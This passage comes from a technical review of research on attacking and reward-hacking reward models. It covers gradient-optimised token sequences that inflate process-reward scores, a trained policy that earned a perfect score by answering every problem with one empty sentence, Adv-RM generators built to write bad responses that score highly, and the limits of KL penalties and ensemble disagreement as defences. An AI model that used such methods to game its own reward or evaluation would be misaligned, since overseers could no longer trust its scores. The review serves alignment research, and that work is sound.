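| | 100 | 0.954 | 0.924 |
| Skywork-7B | 0 | 0.287 | 0.320 |
| | 1 | 0.222 | 0.261 |
| | 50 | 0.352 | 0.389 |
| | 100 | 0.346 | 0.377 |
| Qwen-7B | 0 | 0.658 | 0.287 |
| | 1 | 0.355 | 0.309 |
| | 50 | 0.354 | 0.282 |
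| | 100 | 0.437 | 0.245 |

Eight new solutions is a tiny sample, but the attack on Skywork-1.5B clearly worked on nearly all of them. They averaged 0.924 with the sequence added, and no score can exceed 1, so their total was only about 0.61 below the maximum of 8. Two solutions at or below 0.5 would have put the total at least 1 below the maximum, so at least seven of the eight must have scored above 0.5. It's unclear how often the sequence would work on easier problems or on solutions from other models.

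The 2024 column is weaker evidence because it gives the best score reached during the search, when some positions may still have been blends.

On the other two models, the changes are small enough that a shift in one solution's score could account for them. Skywork-7B's average gain of 0.070 on the 2025 problems, for instance, could come from a single solution's score rising by 0.56. These averages are unstable even without an attack. The Qwen model's starting average was 0.658 on one set of eight wrong solutions and 0.287 on the other.

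The successful sequences consisted mostly of mathematical connecting words and formatting tokens, which the model seems to associate with good solutions. Tiwari and colleagues infer that the model works as a "fluency-weighted pattern matcher", but a hundred of these tokens in a row are hardly fluent, and the researchers themselves class this output as unnatural text in their overview of the attacks.

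Tiwari and colleagues also measured how far the high scores extend around each sequence. They perturbed the sequence, plotted the score as a surface and computed the volume beneath it. For 100 tokens on Skywork-1.5B, the volume was 1.49 around the optimised sequence and 0.69 around random tokens. They interpreted this as a wide peak that is stable under small changes to the sequence.

However, volume depends on a peak's height as well as its width. If two peaks were equally wide but one was 2.2 times as high on average, their volumes would also differ by a factor of 2.2, and the optimised sequence starts from a much higher score. The Qwen model had the largest volume, 1.57 against 0.42 for random tokens, even though the attack on it failed. A simpler test would be to replace some of the 100 tokens at random and count how many replacements it takes to lower the score.

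### Did the larger models resist, or did the search fail?

Tiwari and colleagues suggest that Skywork-7B's size gives it some protection. They write that the Qwen model "resists optimization entirely" and attribute this to the minimum rule. However, a search that was too weak would produce the same figures, and the single-token results suggest that this is what happened.

Adding one optimised token lowered Skywork-7B's score on the 2024 solutions from 0.287 to 0.222, and the Qwen model's from 0.658 to 0.355. These are the best scores the search reached. The vocabulary includes spaces, line breaks and other tokens with almost no content, and it would be surprising if every one of them lowered the Qwen model's score by 0.3. The search probably missed tokens that barely change the score, as well as those that raise it. Trying all 150,000 tokens on eight solutions would test this without gradients,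 and would take about 1.2 million passes through the model.

The longer sequences on Skywork-7B raise the same suspicion. An attacker with 100 tokens can reuse the best 50 and look for harmless filler, yet the 100-token result was slightly lower than the 50-token one. The published settings list one learning rate, one penalty schedule and one random seed, and settings that suit the 1.5B model may not suit the others.

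Tamber and colleagues' results also give little support to the idea that larger models are more robust. Their HotFlip attack succeeded more often against the 8B version of Skywork-Reward-V2 than against the 3B version. Their retriever tests showed that a failed attack with one fixed budget is weak evidence of robustness.

The argument about the minimum rule is more plausible. If three steps score 0.9, 0.2 and 0.6, only the second affects the minimum, so the gradient carries no information about the other two. Once the second step rises above 0.6, the third becomes the lowest and the search has to raise that one. Tiwari and colleagues add that raising one step's score lowers others. This makes the search harder, but a sequence placed before the solution can influence every step, and the rule doesn't prevent it from raising them all.

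The Qwen model also differed from the other family in its training objective and in where its sequence was placed, as well as in the rule. Strange tokens before the first step might look like an error in that step, which would lower the minimum however good the search was. To separate these explanations, someone would have to attack the same model at the same position under both rules.

### Changes in wording and changes in logic

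Before the gradient attack, Tiwari and colleagues tested the two 7B models with edits that need no access to the reward model. GPT-4o rewrote solutions, keeping the reasoning intact in some versions and making it invalid in others. It also checked the edits, and people reviewed the cases with the largest score changes.

Rewording, padding, shortening and reordering barely mattered. Each lowered the average score by 0.04 or less on both models. The damaging edits had these average effects:

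| Edit | Qwen-7B | Skywork-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Different numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| False assumption added to the reasoning | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Unrelated question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Question removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Tiwari and colleagues conclude that current process reward models are fluency detectors rather than reasoning verifiers. This conclusion fits Skywork-7B's small response to false assumptions, but it is too strong for the Qwen model, which deducted about 0.8 points for changed numbers and false assumptions and almost nothing for changes in style. A model that detected only fluency would have missed both errors, because the damaged solutions read as well as the originals.

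The results for unrelated questions are harder to use because the paper's text conflicts with its averages. According to the text, Skywork-7B reliably penalises the mismatch, with typical drops of about 0.8, while the Qwen model largely misses it. But the average drop is larger for the Qwen model.

### A policy trained on the step scores

An attacker with access to the reward model's gradients may find weaknesses that a policy would never come across in training. To see what a policy does find, Tiwari and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small chatbot, on the AIME 2024 problems with the reward model's score as the only reward. They used GRPO, which samples a group of responses to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The policy had access to the scores but not the gradients.

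With Skywork-1.5B as the reward model, the score rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy stayed near zero, peaking at 3–4%. With the Qwen model, the score reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The paper's abstract gives a combined result for the two runs, with scores above 0.9 and accuracy below 4%.

By the end of the Qwen run, the policy answered every problem with the same sentence, which said it would solve the problem step by step. The sentence contains no mathematics and so no mathematical error. The minimum rule favours such a short response because an extra step can lower the minimum but never raise it. The model that had apparently resisted the gradient attack thus gave a perfect score to a worthless response, which the policy found without any gradients from the reward model. The two tasks differ, since the policy could write anything while the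 gradient attack had to work around an existing wrong solution. Even so, the result shows that the minimum rule doesn't protect the Qwen model in general.

A KL penalty might not help much against this response. The starting model probably already gives such an opening a fairly high probability, so the only unusual thing about the response is that it stops there.

For the Skywork run, Tiwari and colleagues tried to work out how much of the gain came from style. They took the trained policy's solutions to AIME 2025 problems, had them reworded without changing the mathematics, and scored them again. The average scores were 0.246 for the original policy, 0.641 for the trained policy and 0.472 for the trained policy after rewording. The calculation is then

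total gain = 0.641 − 0.246 = 0.395

lost through rewording = 0.641 − 0.472 = 0.169

share attributed to style = 0.169 / 0.395 ≈ 43%

Rewording ordinary solutions lowered Skywork-7B's score by only 0.02 on average, so a drop of 0.169 is unusually large. The comparison is imperfect because the policy was trained against the 1.5B model, and the calculation doesn't include a matching figure for rewording the original policy's solutions.

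The other 57% of the gain, which Tiwari and colleagues call the "content component", does not show that the policy reasoned better, since it still solved almost none of its training problems. Some of its steps may have improved without leading to a right answer. Otherwise, this part of the gain is also reward hacking, through content that the reward model scores higher even after rewording. The 43% applies only to the Skywork run, not to the Qwen run, where the policy wrote no solutions.

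The choice of problems limits how far the accuracy figures generalise. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so 3.3% is a single problem, and a chatbot this small could solve almost none of them before training. When a policy rarely writes a correct solution, training has few to reinforce, whatever the reward. The experiment shows that these scores can rise with no gain in accuracy, but a policy might not exploit them in the same way on problems it can often solve.

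### Training a process reward model against a generator

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) presents APRM, a method intended to make these models harder to fool. It trains two copies of Llama-3.1-8B against each other. One copy, the generator, is trained to rewrite a correct step from a worked solution so that it is wrong but looks right. The other, the process reward model, classifies the rewritten step as correct or incorrect. The generator receives +1 if the reward model accepts a wrong step, 0 if the reward model catches it, and −1 if the rewritten step is still correct. The reward model receives +1 for a right classification and −1 for a wrong one.

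A program decides whether a rewritten step is correct by comparing it with the original using checks on algebra, numbers and units, without using a language model. To stop the reward model from forgetting old errors, half of its training examples are original steps and the other half come from current and earlier versions of the generator.

The errors became subtler as training went on. In a problem about a die whose faces change after the first roll, the early generator miscounted the odd faces. A later version calculated the probability correctly in each of the two cases but gave them equal weight in the average, although one case was twice as likely as the other.

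Juneja and colleagues mainly tested the reward model by using it to guide four larger language models on five mathematics benchmarks, where it chose among up to five candidates at each step. They report an average gain of 3.4 percentage points over ReST-MCTS, the strongest process reward model they compared it with. Averaging their individual results, with each benchmark weighted equally, gives a smaller gain of about 2.3 points. Some of the printed averages can't be right, because those for Gemma-3-27B differ by 12.6 points while the largest difference on any single benchmark is 6.4.

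The gain also varies by benchmark. On MATH500, which resembles the training data, APRM matched ReST-MCTS with one model and did slightly worse with the other three. On OlympiadBench, which has harder competition problems, it beat ReST-MCTS with all four, by 5.2 points on average. This supports the claim that generated errors help the reward model with unfamiliar problems.

APRM also worked as a training signal. When Juneja and colleagues trained Gemma-3-12B with reinforcement learning, its accuracy on MATH500 rose from 76.8% to 80.0% with a reward for correct final answers alone, to 83.0% when they added step scores from ReST-MCTS, and to 86.8% when they added step scores from APRM instead. So step scores can help a policy even when they come from a model without this adversarial training. The policy didn't collapse as it did for Tiwari and colleagues, probably in part because it could already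 solve most of the problems and an empty response could never earn the reward for a correct answer.

The paper includes a proof that the two players converge to an equilibrium, a state in which neither can gain by changing its strategy alone. The proof concerns probabilities over outputs, and Juneja and colleagues say they don't claim to have found the equilibrium. The proof also assumes that the penalties on each player are enough to stabilise the game, which isn't guaranteed when the penalty coefficients are 0.01 and each player's rewards depend on the other's behaviour.

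Juneja and colleagues did not test APRM against optimised token sequences, and its training gives little reason to expect protection from them. The checking program accepts a rewritten step only if it is between half and twice the original's length and stays close to its wording. The reward model is therefore trained on plausible errors and never on anything like 100 connecting words after a finished solution. Tamber and colleagues found that training on inserted sentences did little to protect against token swaps, so resistance to one kind of attack may not extend to another. APRM missed even some plausible errors, such as solutions that applied a theorem without checking its conditions.

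## Searching for the highest-scoring response from scratch

The attacks so far edited or added to an existing response. An attacker can also start from nothing and search for the text that a reward model scores highest. A computer can try every single-token response, but there are far too many longer responses to try them all, so any search among them may miss the highest-scoring one.

### Scoring every one-token response

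In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten open reward models to score every one-token response to the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The models had 2 to 27 billion parameters, and nine were from the top twenty on the RewardBench leaderboard. The search requires access only to the models' scores.

Four of the models are built on Google's Gemma 2, which has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens. The other six use versions of Llama 3, with about 128,000. Scoring every one-token response to a single prompt therefore takes about 1.8 million passes across all ten models. Adding a second token would raise the number of responses for a single Llama-based model from 128,000 to about 16 billion. At 1,000 responses per second, for example, the one-token search would take that model about two minutes and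 the two-token search about 190 days.

Eight of the ten models gave their highest score to a form of "love", and the other two gave theirs to "life" and "freedom". These top responses were mostly sensible, but the rest of the rankings contained some odd results. One 8B model based on Llama 3 gave its second-highest score to the special end-of-text token, which is practically an empty response. Three identifiers from programming languages were also in that model's top twenty.

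The lowest-scoring responses varied more between models. A 2B model based on Gemma gave its lowest scores to words for violence, slurs and profanities, while a 3B model based on Llama, from the same developer, gave its lowest scores mostly to fragments of code. Both also gave very low scores to some ordinary words for minority groups. Christian and colleagues suspect that these words appear mostly in rejected responses in the training data, but the developers' documentation has too little detail to confirm this.

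### How much the models disagreed

Raw scores can't be compared between models, since the average token scored −30.4 on one and +16.6 on another. Christian and colleagues therefore compared rankings using Kendall's τ. This is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so it is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

The ten models' token rankings all correlated positively with one another, though some only weakly. A second test compared the models' rankings with human ones, using 7,530 things, people and concepts from EloEverything, a website where visitors choose which of two items they rank higher. The average τ between two reward models was 0.55, which means two models typically agreed on the order of about 78% of item pairs. The average τ between the models and the website's visitors was 0.29, or agreement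 on about 64% of pairs.

Five models ranked "Unconditional love" first, one ranked "Sports bra" first, and another ranked *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, a book about minds and mathematics, first. The visitors aren't a representative sample, and the question has no correct answer, but few people would call a sports bra the greatest thing ever. Searching a list of ordinary phrases was enough to find a response that one of the leading reward models badly overrated.

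Some of the disagreement comes from the backbone. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, repeated the search on the same ten models with 54 versions of the prompt. On the positive versions, Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement higher than Gemma-based models did, and words about relationships lower. The underlying language models' probabilities for these words differed in the same way.

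To test whether the backbone was responsible, they trained reward models on both backbones with identical preference data and settings. The gap narrowed early in training and then stopped closing. Mostly removing it took roughly 100,000 preference pairs or more, and even that much data didn't bring Qwen-based models into line with the other two. This is better evidence of the backbone's influence than the correlations among the original ten models, which also differed in developer, size and training data. It also gives some reason to expect attacks to transfer more easily between reward models that share a backbone, although the experiment didn't test attacks.

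### What changed when the prompt changed

Replacing "greatest" with "best" barely affected the rankings. Replacing it with "worst" moved negative words up, as it should, but the new ranking wasn't simply the old one reversed. Many tokens, including code fragments, scored badly on both prompts, and a few, including "depends" and "impossible", scored well on both.

Those evasive answers are the most useful to an attacker because they score fairly high whether the question asks for the best thing or the worst. A policy in training could exploit the same weakness by learning to give one non-committal reply to many prompts.

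Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones, which Christian and colleagues liken to people's preference for familiar things. The effect was significant in all ten models for "best", eight for "greatest" and seven for "worst". After they controlled for how positive each word was, it was significant in two models for "best", five for "greatest" and eight for "worst". So on the "best" prompt, most of the preference for common words was probably a preference for positive ones.

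### Longer responses

For longer responses, Christian and colleagues switched to white-box access and adapted GCG, the gradient-guided search, to maximise the score of the 2B Gemma-based model. They also adopted changes from a later version of GCG, because the original tended to return to strings it had already tried when the response was very short.

On the "greatest" prompt, a token for "LOVE" alone had scored 4.56. The best sequences of two or three tokens scored between 9.0 and 9.5 and consisted of a word like "love" or "life" with bold formatting or punctuation around it. The formatting or punctuation therefore seems to have added about as much to the score as the word did.

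Much longer sequences scored only slightly higher. The best one for "What is the best thing ever?" scored 9.68 and was an ungrammatical mix of praise, formatting and friendly phrases. The search may have stalled, since its results depended on the starting string. Christian and colleagues don't report the model's score for a well-written answer to the same question, so these results don't show that the strings would outscore one.

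### How rare very large errors are

Even a reward model with some absurdly high-scoring strings might be safe to train against if the KL penalty kept the policy away from them. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, worked out when the penalty can do this. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They write the score as

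U = V + X

where V is the real quality of a response and X is the reward model's error. The answer depends on how quickly large errors become rare. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than every exponential curve as x grows. Otherwise its tail is light. Here the light tail is 10^(−x/5) and the heavy one is 1/x²:

| Chance of an error above | Light tail | Heavy tail |
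|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 20 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 400 |
| 100 | 1 in 10²⁰ | 1 in 10,000 |

The two look the same at 10, but by 100 they differ by a factor of 10¹⁶.

For the proof, imagine a policy that behaves like the starting model except that, with a small probability α, it writes a response scoring above some high threshold t. This raises the average score by roughly αt or more. If the starting model writes such responses with probability q, the KL cost is approximately

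α · ln(α / q)

measured in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Setting α = 1/t keeps the gain at about 1 point or more, whatever the threshold. If the scores follow the two tails above, the costs are:

| Threshold t | Probability α | KL cost, light tail | KL cost, heavy tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.41 | 0.046 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.45 | 0.0069 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 0.46 | 0.000014 |

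With the heavy tail, the KL divergence needed to gain the extra point falls towards zero as the threshold rises, whereas with the light tail it never becomes small. The heavy-tail result also holds for a gain of 1,000 points, with α = 1,000/t. The policy still behaves as before in almost every case, so its average real quality hardly changes, provided that quality itself has a light tail. Kwa and colleagues use the term "catastrophic Goodhart" for this outcome, in which the policy gets a very high score with almost no KL divergence and no improvement in quality.

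If the error is light-tailed and independent of quality, optimisation still helps. The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies the starting probability of each response by

e^(U/β) = e^(V/β) · e^(X/β)

When V and X are independent, the second factor doesn't change how quality is distributed. The first factor gives more weight to better responses, and increasingly so as β gets smaller. Average quality therefore rises as the penalty is relaxed, and it rises without limit if quality has no upper limit.

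Independence is a strong assumption. Kwa and colleagues show what can happen without it. Suppose quality follows a standard normal distribution, and the error is normal with a standard deviation of 2 for responses with quality between −1 and 1, but zero for all others. Both tails are light. A response can then score 10 by having a quality of 10, which has a probability of about 1 in 10²³, or by being mediocre and having an error of 9 or more, which is vastly more likely. Selecting for ever higher scores therefore yields mediocre responses. (The paper gives their average quality in the limit as 0. It is actually 1, because high scores still favour the best of the mediocre responses, but the conclusion is the same.)

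### What later work changed

Later papers put more weight on this dependence. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) also traces the problem to the tail of the gap between goal and measure, and separates cases where further optimisation is useless from cases where it does harm. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the independence assumption and finds that the outcome depends on how the error varies with the goal as well as on the error's tail.

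*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) gives a simple case in which light tails don't prevent reward hacking. Suppose the scores of right and wrong answers both follow normal distributions, with a higher mean for right answers (μ_c > μ_w) but a wider spread for wrong ones (σ_w > σ_c). Picking the best of N answers helps at first. As N grows, the top score increasingly belongs to a wrong answer, and the wrong answers catch up at roughly

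N = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)]

If right answers score 1 point higher on average and the standard deviations differ by 0.3, this comes to about 260 samples. A developer who tested only the best of 16 would see accuracy improve and might not notice the problem.

A different penalty may help with heavy tails. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) replaces KL with Rényi divergence, which more heavily penalizes making rare responses much more common. As the threshold rises in the heavy-tailed example above, the KL divergence approaches zero, but the Rényi divergence of order 2 stays near 0.69. The paper proves that capping the Rényi divergence limits the rise in the score for a class of tails that includes some heavy ones, though not power laws such as 1/x².

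### Testing two reward models

A real reward model accepts a finite number of possible inputs, so its scores have a maximum and can't be strictly heavy-tailed. They could still behave like heavy-tailed scores over the range that matters. Kwa and colleagues looked for signs of this in two open models, an OpenAssistant reward model based on Pythia-1.4B and the larger Starling-7B-alpha.

Kwa and colleagues first scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. The Pythia model's scores were close to a normal distribution, which has a light tail. Starling's were ambiguous, with more high scores than a normal distribution would produce. They then had Llama 2 7B-chat, an ordinary chatbot, write 16,000 texts of up to 133 tokens, and Starling's scores for these were roughly normal. They gave this result more weight because a policy starts out as a chatbot, not a source of random tokens.

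A sample of 16,000 gives very little evidence about events rarer than 1 in 16,000, which are the events the theorem concerns. To reach further into the tail, the paper used white-box access and Accelerated Coordinate Gradient (ACG), a faster variant of GCG from Haize Labs. ACG ran for 1,000 iterations on sequences of 133 tokens to maximize Starling's score.

The highest score ACG found was 2.24, against an average of about −0.33 for the chatbot's own texts. The chatbot gave the winning string a log-probability of −1,339.7. Suppose a policy wrote this string 1% of the time and otherwise behaved like the chatbot:

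gain in average score = 0.01 × (2.24 + 0.33) ≈ 0.026

KL cost = 0.01 × (ln 0.01 + 1,339.7) ≈ 13.35 nats

That is a very poor use of 13.35 nats, since the policy could instead use them to restrict itself to the best-scoring 1 in about 630,000 of the chatbot's responses.

Kwa and colleagues concluded that the scores of open reward models are consistent with light-tailed error. The evidence is limited because they tested only two models and, as they acknowledge, a stronger search might have found far higher scores. They also measured the tail of the score, while the theorem concerns the tail of the error. A light-tailed score makes a heavy-tailed error unlikely, but measuring the error itself would require gold judgements of the responses. *Whether or Where?* (2026), which proposes a tail diagnostic for best-of-N selection, likewise calls for independent ground truth to verify the results.

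Kwa and colleagues don't treat light tails as proof of safety. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023) that too much optimisation against a reward model lowers real quality. Given that result, if the errors are light-tailed, the most likely explanation is that they aren't independent of quality. In that case, the KL penalty alone can't explain why reinforcement learning from human feedback has worked as well as it has.

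### Could a policy find these strings by sampling?

A policy learns only from responses it writes, and it would essentially never write the ACG string by chance. Its log-probability of −1,339.7 corresponds to about 1 in 10⁵⁸², which is nearly as unlikely as picking all 133 tokens at random from the chatbot's vocabulary of 32,000. ACG's objective did not favour text that a language model might plausibly produce.

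The KL penalty would also outweigh the policy's gain from writing the string. At a β of 0.05, a policy that always wrote it would lose about 67 points of reward to the penalty and gain less than 3. We would learn much more about which strings benefit a penalised policy from a gradient search that maximised the penalised reward instead of the raw score.

However, a policy can reach the final string gradually. If slightly odd responses score slightly higher, training makes them more common, and the policy can then sample still odder ones. Kwa and colleagues demonstrated this by training a small Pythia model with an artificial reward that gave a heavy-tailed bonus for using the word "the". They adjusted the KL penalty during training to hold the divergence near a target. Midway through, the policy wrote reasonable text with too many uses of "the". Later it wrote almost nothing but "the", and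 its score passed a billion. They had built the flaw into the reward on purpose, and capping the reward would have prevented the outcome. The experiment therefore shows how a policy can get to such text, but not how often this happens with real reward models.

Gradient search can therefore find strings that no policy would reach and miss weaknesses that a policy finds easily. In Tiwari and colleagues' experiments, the search failed against the Qwen model, yet a policy got a perfect score from that model with one empty sentence. Zhang and colleagues later used reinforcement learning to find high-scoring gibberish, so a policy can sometimes reach even very unnatural text.

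## Generator models trained to write high-scoring, low-quality responses

In ordinary training, a policy drifts into bad responses only where the reward model happens to overrate them, which may take many steps. An attacker can find such responses faster by rewarding a policy for bad responses that score well. The scores are easy to obtain, but people can't read every response during training to confirm that it is bad, so the attacker needs an automatic substitute for human judgement.

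Adv-RM, a method from Bukharin and colleagues, trains a language model to write responses that score high on the target reward model and low on a second one. The second model's score is a substitute for a direct measure of quality. The attacker needs access only to the two models' scores.

### How Adv-RM rewards its generator

The simplest version of the idea would reward disagreement between the two models, but disagreement alone doesn't make a response bad. Suppose one response scores 4 on the target and 2 on the second model, and another scores 1 and −1. The gap is 2 in both cases, yet both models rate the first response well above average. (Bukharin and colleagues rescaled the scores of every model to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.)

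They therefore multiplied the second score by a weight λ, which they tuned over 8, 10 and 12. They also required the target's score to exceed a threshold T(x), the average that the target gives to ordinary responses to the same prompt. With R₁ for the target's score and R₂ for the second model's, the generator's reward is

R₁ − λR₂ if R₁ > T(x)

R₁ − 25 otherwise

With λ = 8 and a threshold of 0, it works out like this:

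| Target | Second model | Calculation | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | −1.0 | 1.5 + 8 | 9.5 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 − 12 | −10.5 |
| 4.0 | 2.0 | 4 − 16 | −12.0 |
| 1.0 | −1.0 | 1 + 8 | 9.0 |
| −0.5 | −3.0 | −0.5 − 25 | −25.5 |

The printed formula subtracts a constant C, which the paper's appendix sets to −25. Taken literally, that would add 25 points to the reward. The last response in the table would then earn 24.5, more than any other, and the generator would learn to score badly on the target. According to the text, the constant should lower the reward for responses below the threshold, so it must be a penalty of 25 points.

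Once a response is over the threshold, raising the target's score by 1 adds 1 to the reward, while lowering the second model's score by 1 adds 8. The generator therefore gains most by writing responses that the second model scores lower, and an attack can succeed with a score barely above the target's average. The gradient searches, by contrast, were meant to maximize the target's score.

Bukharin and colleagues trained the generator, starting from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with RLOO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples several responses to each prompt (here four) and compares each one's reward with the average of the others. After training, they kept only the responses that exceeded the threshold and whose weighted difference, R₁ − λR₂, was more than 1.96 standard deviations above its average for ordinary responses.

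In the simulated experiments, the full attack succeeded 92.9% of the time. The rate fell to 73.3% without the final filter, to 16.4% with equal weights for the two models, and to zero without the threshold. The attack fails without the threshold because the generator can then collect a large reward for text that the target already scores correctly. If λ is 8, for example, a response that scores −3 on both models earns −3 + 24 = 21 points.

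### A test with a simulated gold judgement

For these experiments, Bukharin and colleagues treated the judgments of a large reward model, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, as ground truth. They used it to relabel a public preference dataset and trained two 8B reward models on the new labels, one as the target and the other as the second model. The two differed only in the random seed that set the order of the training data.

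At test time, the generator produced four attacks on each of 128 prompts, and the one with the largest weighted difference was kept. All 128 met both the basic and the strict criterion for success. The true success rate could still be about 98% rather than 100%, but the attack plainly works in this setting. The result also shows how much a reward model's behaviour on odd text depends on chance, since two models with the same backbone and data disagreed enough for a generator to find text that one of them badly overrated.

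Ordinary training against the target produced far fewer such failures. Bukharin and colleagues trained a normal policy for three times as long as was useful, and its responses succeeded as attacks on 7.6% of the test prompts by the basic criterion and 1.3% by the strict one. The responses often had quirks such as too much formatting, but they weren't much worse than ordinary ones. So it isn't clear that the failures Adv-RM finds are the ones that matter in normal training. The retraining experiments are a better test of that.

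### Attacks on three large reward models

Bukharin and colleagues also attacked three reward models that ranked near the top of the RewardBench benchmark: Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, Nvidia's Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, and the 70B Nvidia model that had defined the ground truth in the simulated experiments. They used the 70B model as the second model when attacking the other two, and an unnamed in-house reward model when attacking the 70B model.

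These tests used only the basic criterion and compared each attack with an ordinary response. Four annotators compared about 50 pairs for each method, without knowing which method had produced them. Two language models, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 405B, also judged responses to 128 prompts. In the table, "overtrained policy" means an ordinary policy trained for too long against the target.

| Target | Attack | Human raters | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
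|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 27B | Adv-RM | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| | Overtrained policy | 20.0% | 32% | 14% |
| | TextFooler | 19.6% | 56% | 2% |
| Nemotron 70B | Adv-RM | 83.0% | 71% | 24% |
| | Overtrained policy | 23.6% | 7% | 3% |
| | TextFooler | 13.2% | 27% | 1% |
| Nemotron 340B | Adv-RM | 78.9% | 76% | 82% |
| | Overtrained policy | 17.7% | 23% | 19% |
| | TextFooler | 17.9% | 38% | 2% |

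The human ratings have standard errors of five or six points, so the difference between the two Nemotron models could be sampling error. The gap between Adv-RM and the other attacks is far too large to be explained that way.

Most of the failed attacks probably come from using a second reward model. The generator can get a large reward when the target overrates a bad response, but also when the second model underrates a good one. A λ of 8 or more strongly rewards these good responses too, and a human rater would agree with the target's score for them.

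The 24% from Llama 405B on the 70B model is harder to explain. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that the attacks may fool language-model judges as well, which would make those judges underestimate the success rate. Their scoring rule may also contribute. They showed each pair in both orders and counted a preference only if it was the same both times, so an attack counts as failed whenever the judge's answer changes with the order. A judge that picked at random would prefer the ordinary response both times in 25% of cases, which is close to Llama 405B's 24%. The paper doesn't report inconsistent judgments separately from consistent preferences for the attack, so we can't tell how often the judge was fooled.

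The choice of judge matters even more for TextFooler's synonym swaps. On the Skywork model, the swaps had a success rate of 56% with DeepSeek-R1 as the judge and 2% with Llama 405B. The two responses in each pair are nearly identical, and the judges may differ in how consistently they detect a slightly awkward word.

### What the generator found, and whether it transfers

Each target had a different weakness. The Skywork model gave high scores to responses that simply repeated the prompt. The 70B model overrated long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the 340B model overrated responses with no punctuation.

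The three models probably have other weaknesses too. Reinforcement learning tends to repeat the first attack that works, so one run may reveal only one of many flaws. Bukharin and colleagues say that their attack examples aren't very diverse.

Bukharin and colleagues found some weak transfer of the attacks involving the Skywork model and none between the two Nemotron models. The method partly explains this result. The attack on the 340B model trained its generator to write text that the 70B model scores low, so that text could hardly have fooled the 70B model too. The same applies to the attack on the Skywork model. The attack on the 70B model is a fairer test because its generator wasn't rewarded for low scores from the 340B model, and it still didn't transfer to that model. An attacker who wanted transfer would reward high scores on several models at once and would need some other signal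 of low quality.

### Why TextFooler did so badly here

In the simulated experiments, TextFooler succeeded on 18.8% of test prompts by the basic criterion and on none by the strict one. In Tamber and colleagues' experiments, token edits succeeded more than 93% of the time against an undefended reward model. These results can both be right because the attacker's task was very different in the two tests.

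Bukharin and colleagues generated 50 edited versions of each response according to their paper's main text, or 100 according to its appendix. Tamber and colleagues allowed up to 131,072, more than a thousand times as many.

The searches also used the scores differently. For TextFooler, Bukharin and colleagues generated a batch of edited versions and picked the one whose score rose most. Tamber and colleagues' beam search could accumulate small gains over hundreds of edits. TextFooler also had fewer edits to choose from, because it swaps in synonyms, which are meant to preserve the meaning.

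The success criterion probably matters most. Tamber and colleagues started from a response that people had already labelled worse, so the attack only had to raise its score. Bukharin and colleagues started from an ordinary response, and the edit had to raise the target's score and lower the gold score relative to the original. If the gold scores follow a normal distribution, the strict criterion also required the edited response to be as bad as the worst 2.5% of ordinary ones, and swapping synonyms will rarely make an average response that bad.

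The TextFooler result is therefore weak evidence about token edits in general. A long beam search might do much better under the same criteria, especially with crude edits that damage the text. Adv-RM also used far more computation than its baselines, since training one generator took 192 GPU-hours.

### What disagreement between reward models can detect

Adv-RM relies on disagreement as a sign of low quality. Bukharin and colleagues tested this in the simulated setting, where they could compare disagreement with the gold score. The correlation was −0.05 for ordinary responses and −0.70 for the generator's responses.

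The target gave similar scores to both sets of responses, which helps explain the difference. A large gap on the attack responses therefore means that the second model scored them very low. The second model was trained on gold labels, and its scores for responses that bad were usually correct. The gaps on ordinary responses are small, and either model's score may be wrong.

A common defence against reward hacking is to train several reward models and subtract their disagreement from the policy's reward. On ordinary responses, this mostly adds noise. It helps only when the policy has moved far enough from normal text for the reward models to disagree strongly.

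Disagreement also can't reveal an error that the models share. We can write the score from model j as

s_j = q + c + u_j

where q is the real quality, c is an error common to all the models and u_j is the model's own error. The gap between two models is u₁ − u₂, in which c has cancelled out. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove the general version: no analysis of the scores alone can separate shared error from real quality. If two models both give a response 1 point, its quality may be 1 with no error, or −2 with a shared error of 3. The scores are the same in both cases.

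Adv-RM also has a problem with errors that both reward models make. The response in the second case is what an attacker wants, because it is bad and both models overrate it. But at λ = 8 its reward is 1 − 8 = −7, so training actively discourages the generator from exploiting faults that the two models share.

More reward models would not solve this. If the errors c and u_j are independent, Afrin and Shihab's formulas give the variance of the error in the average score of J models, and the expected disagreement between them:

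variance of the average's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

expected disagreement = Var(u) · (J − 1)/J

They also bound how far the average score can be expected to overstate the quality of the top response out of K, assuming that very large errors are about as rare as in a normal distribution. Leaving aside errors that affect every response to a prompt equally, the bound is √(2v ln K), where v is the variance of the average's error. With both variances set to 1 and K = 16, this gives:

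| Reward models | Variance of the average's error | Expected disagreement | Bound on overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.88 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 2.47 |
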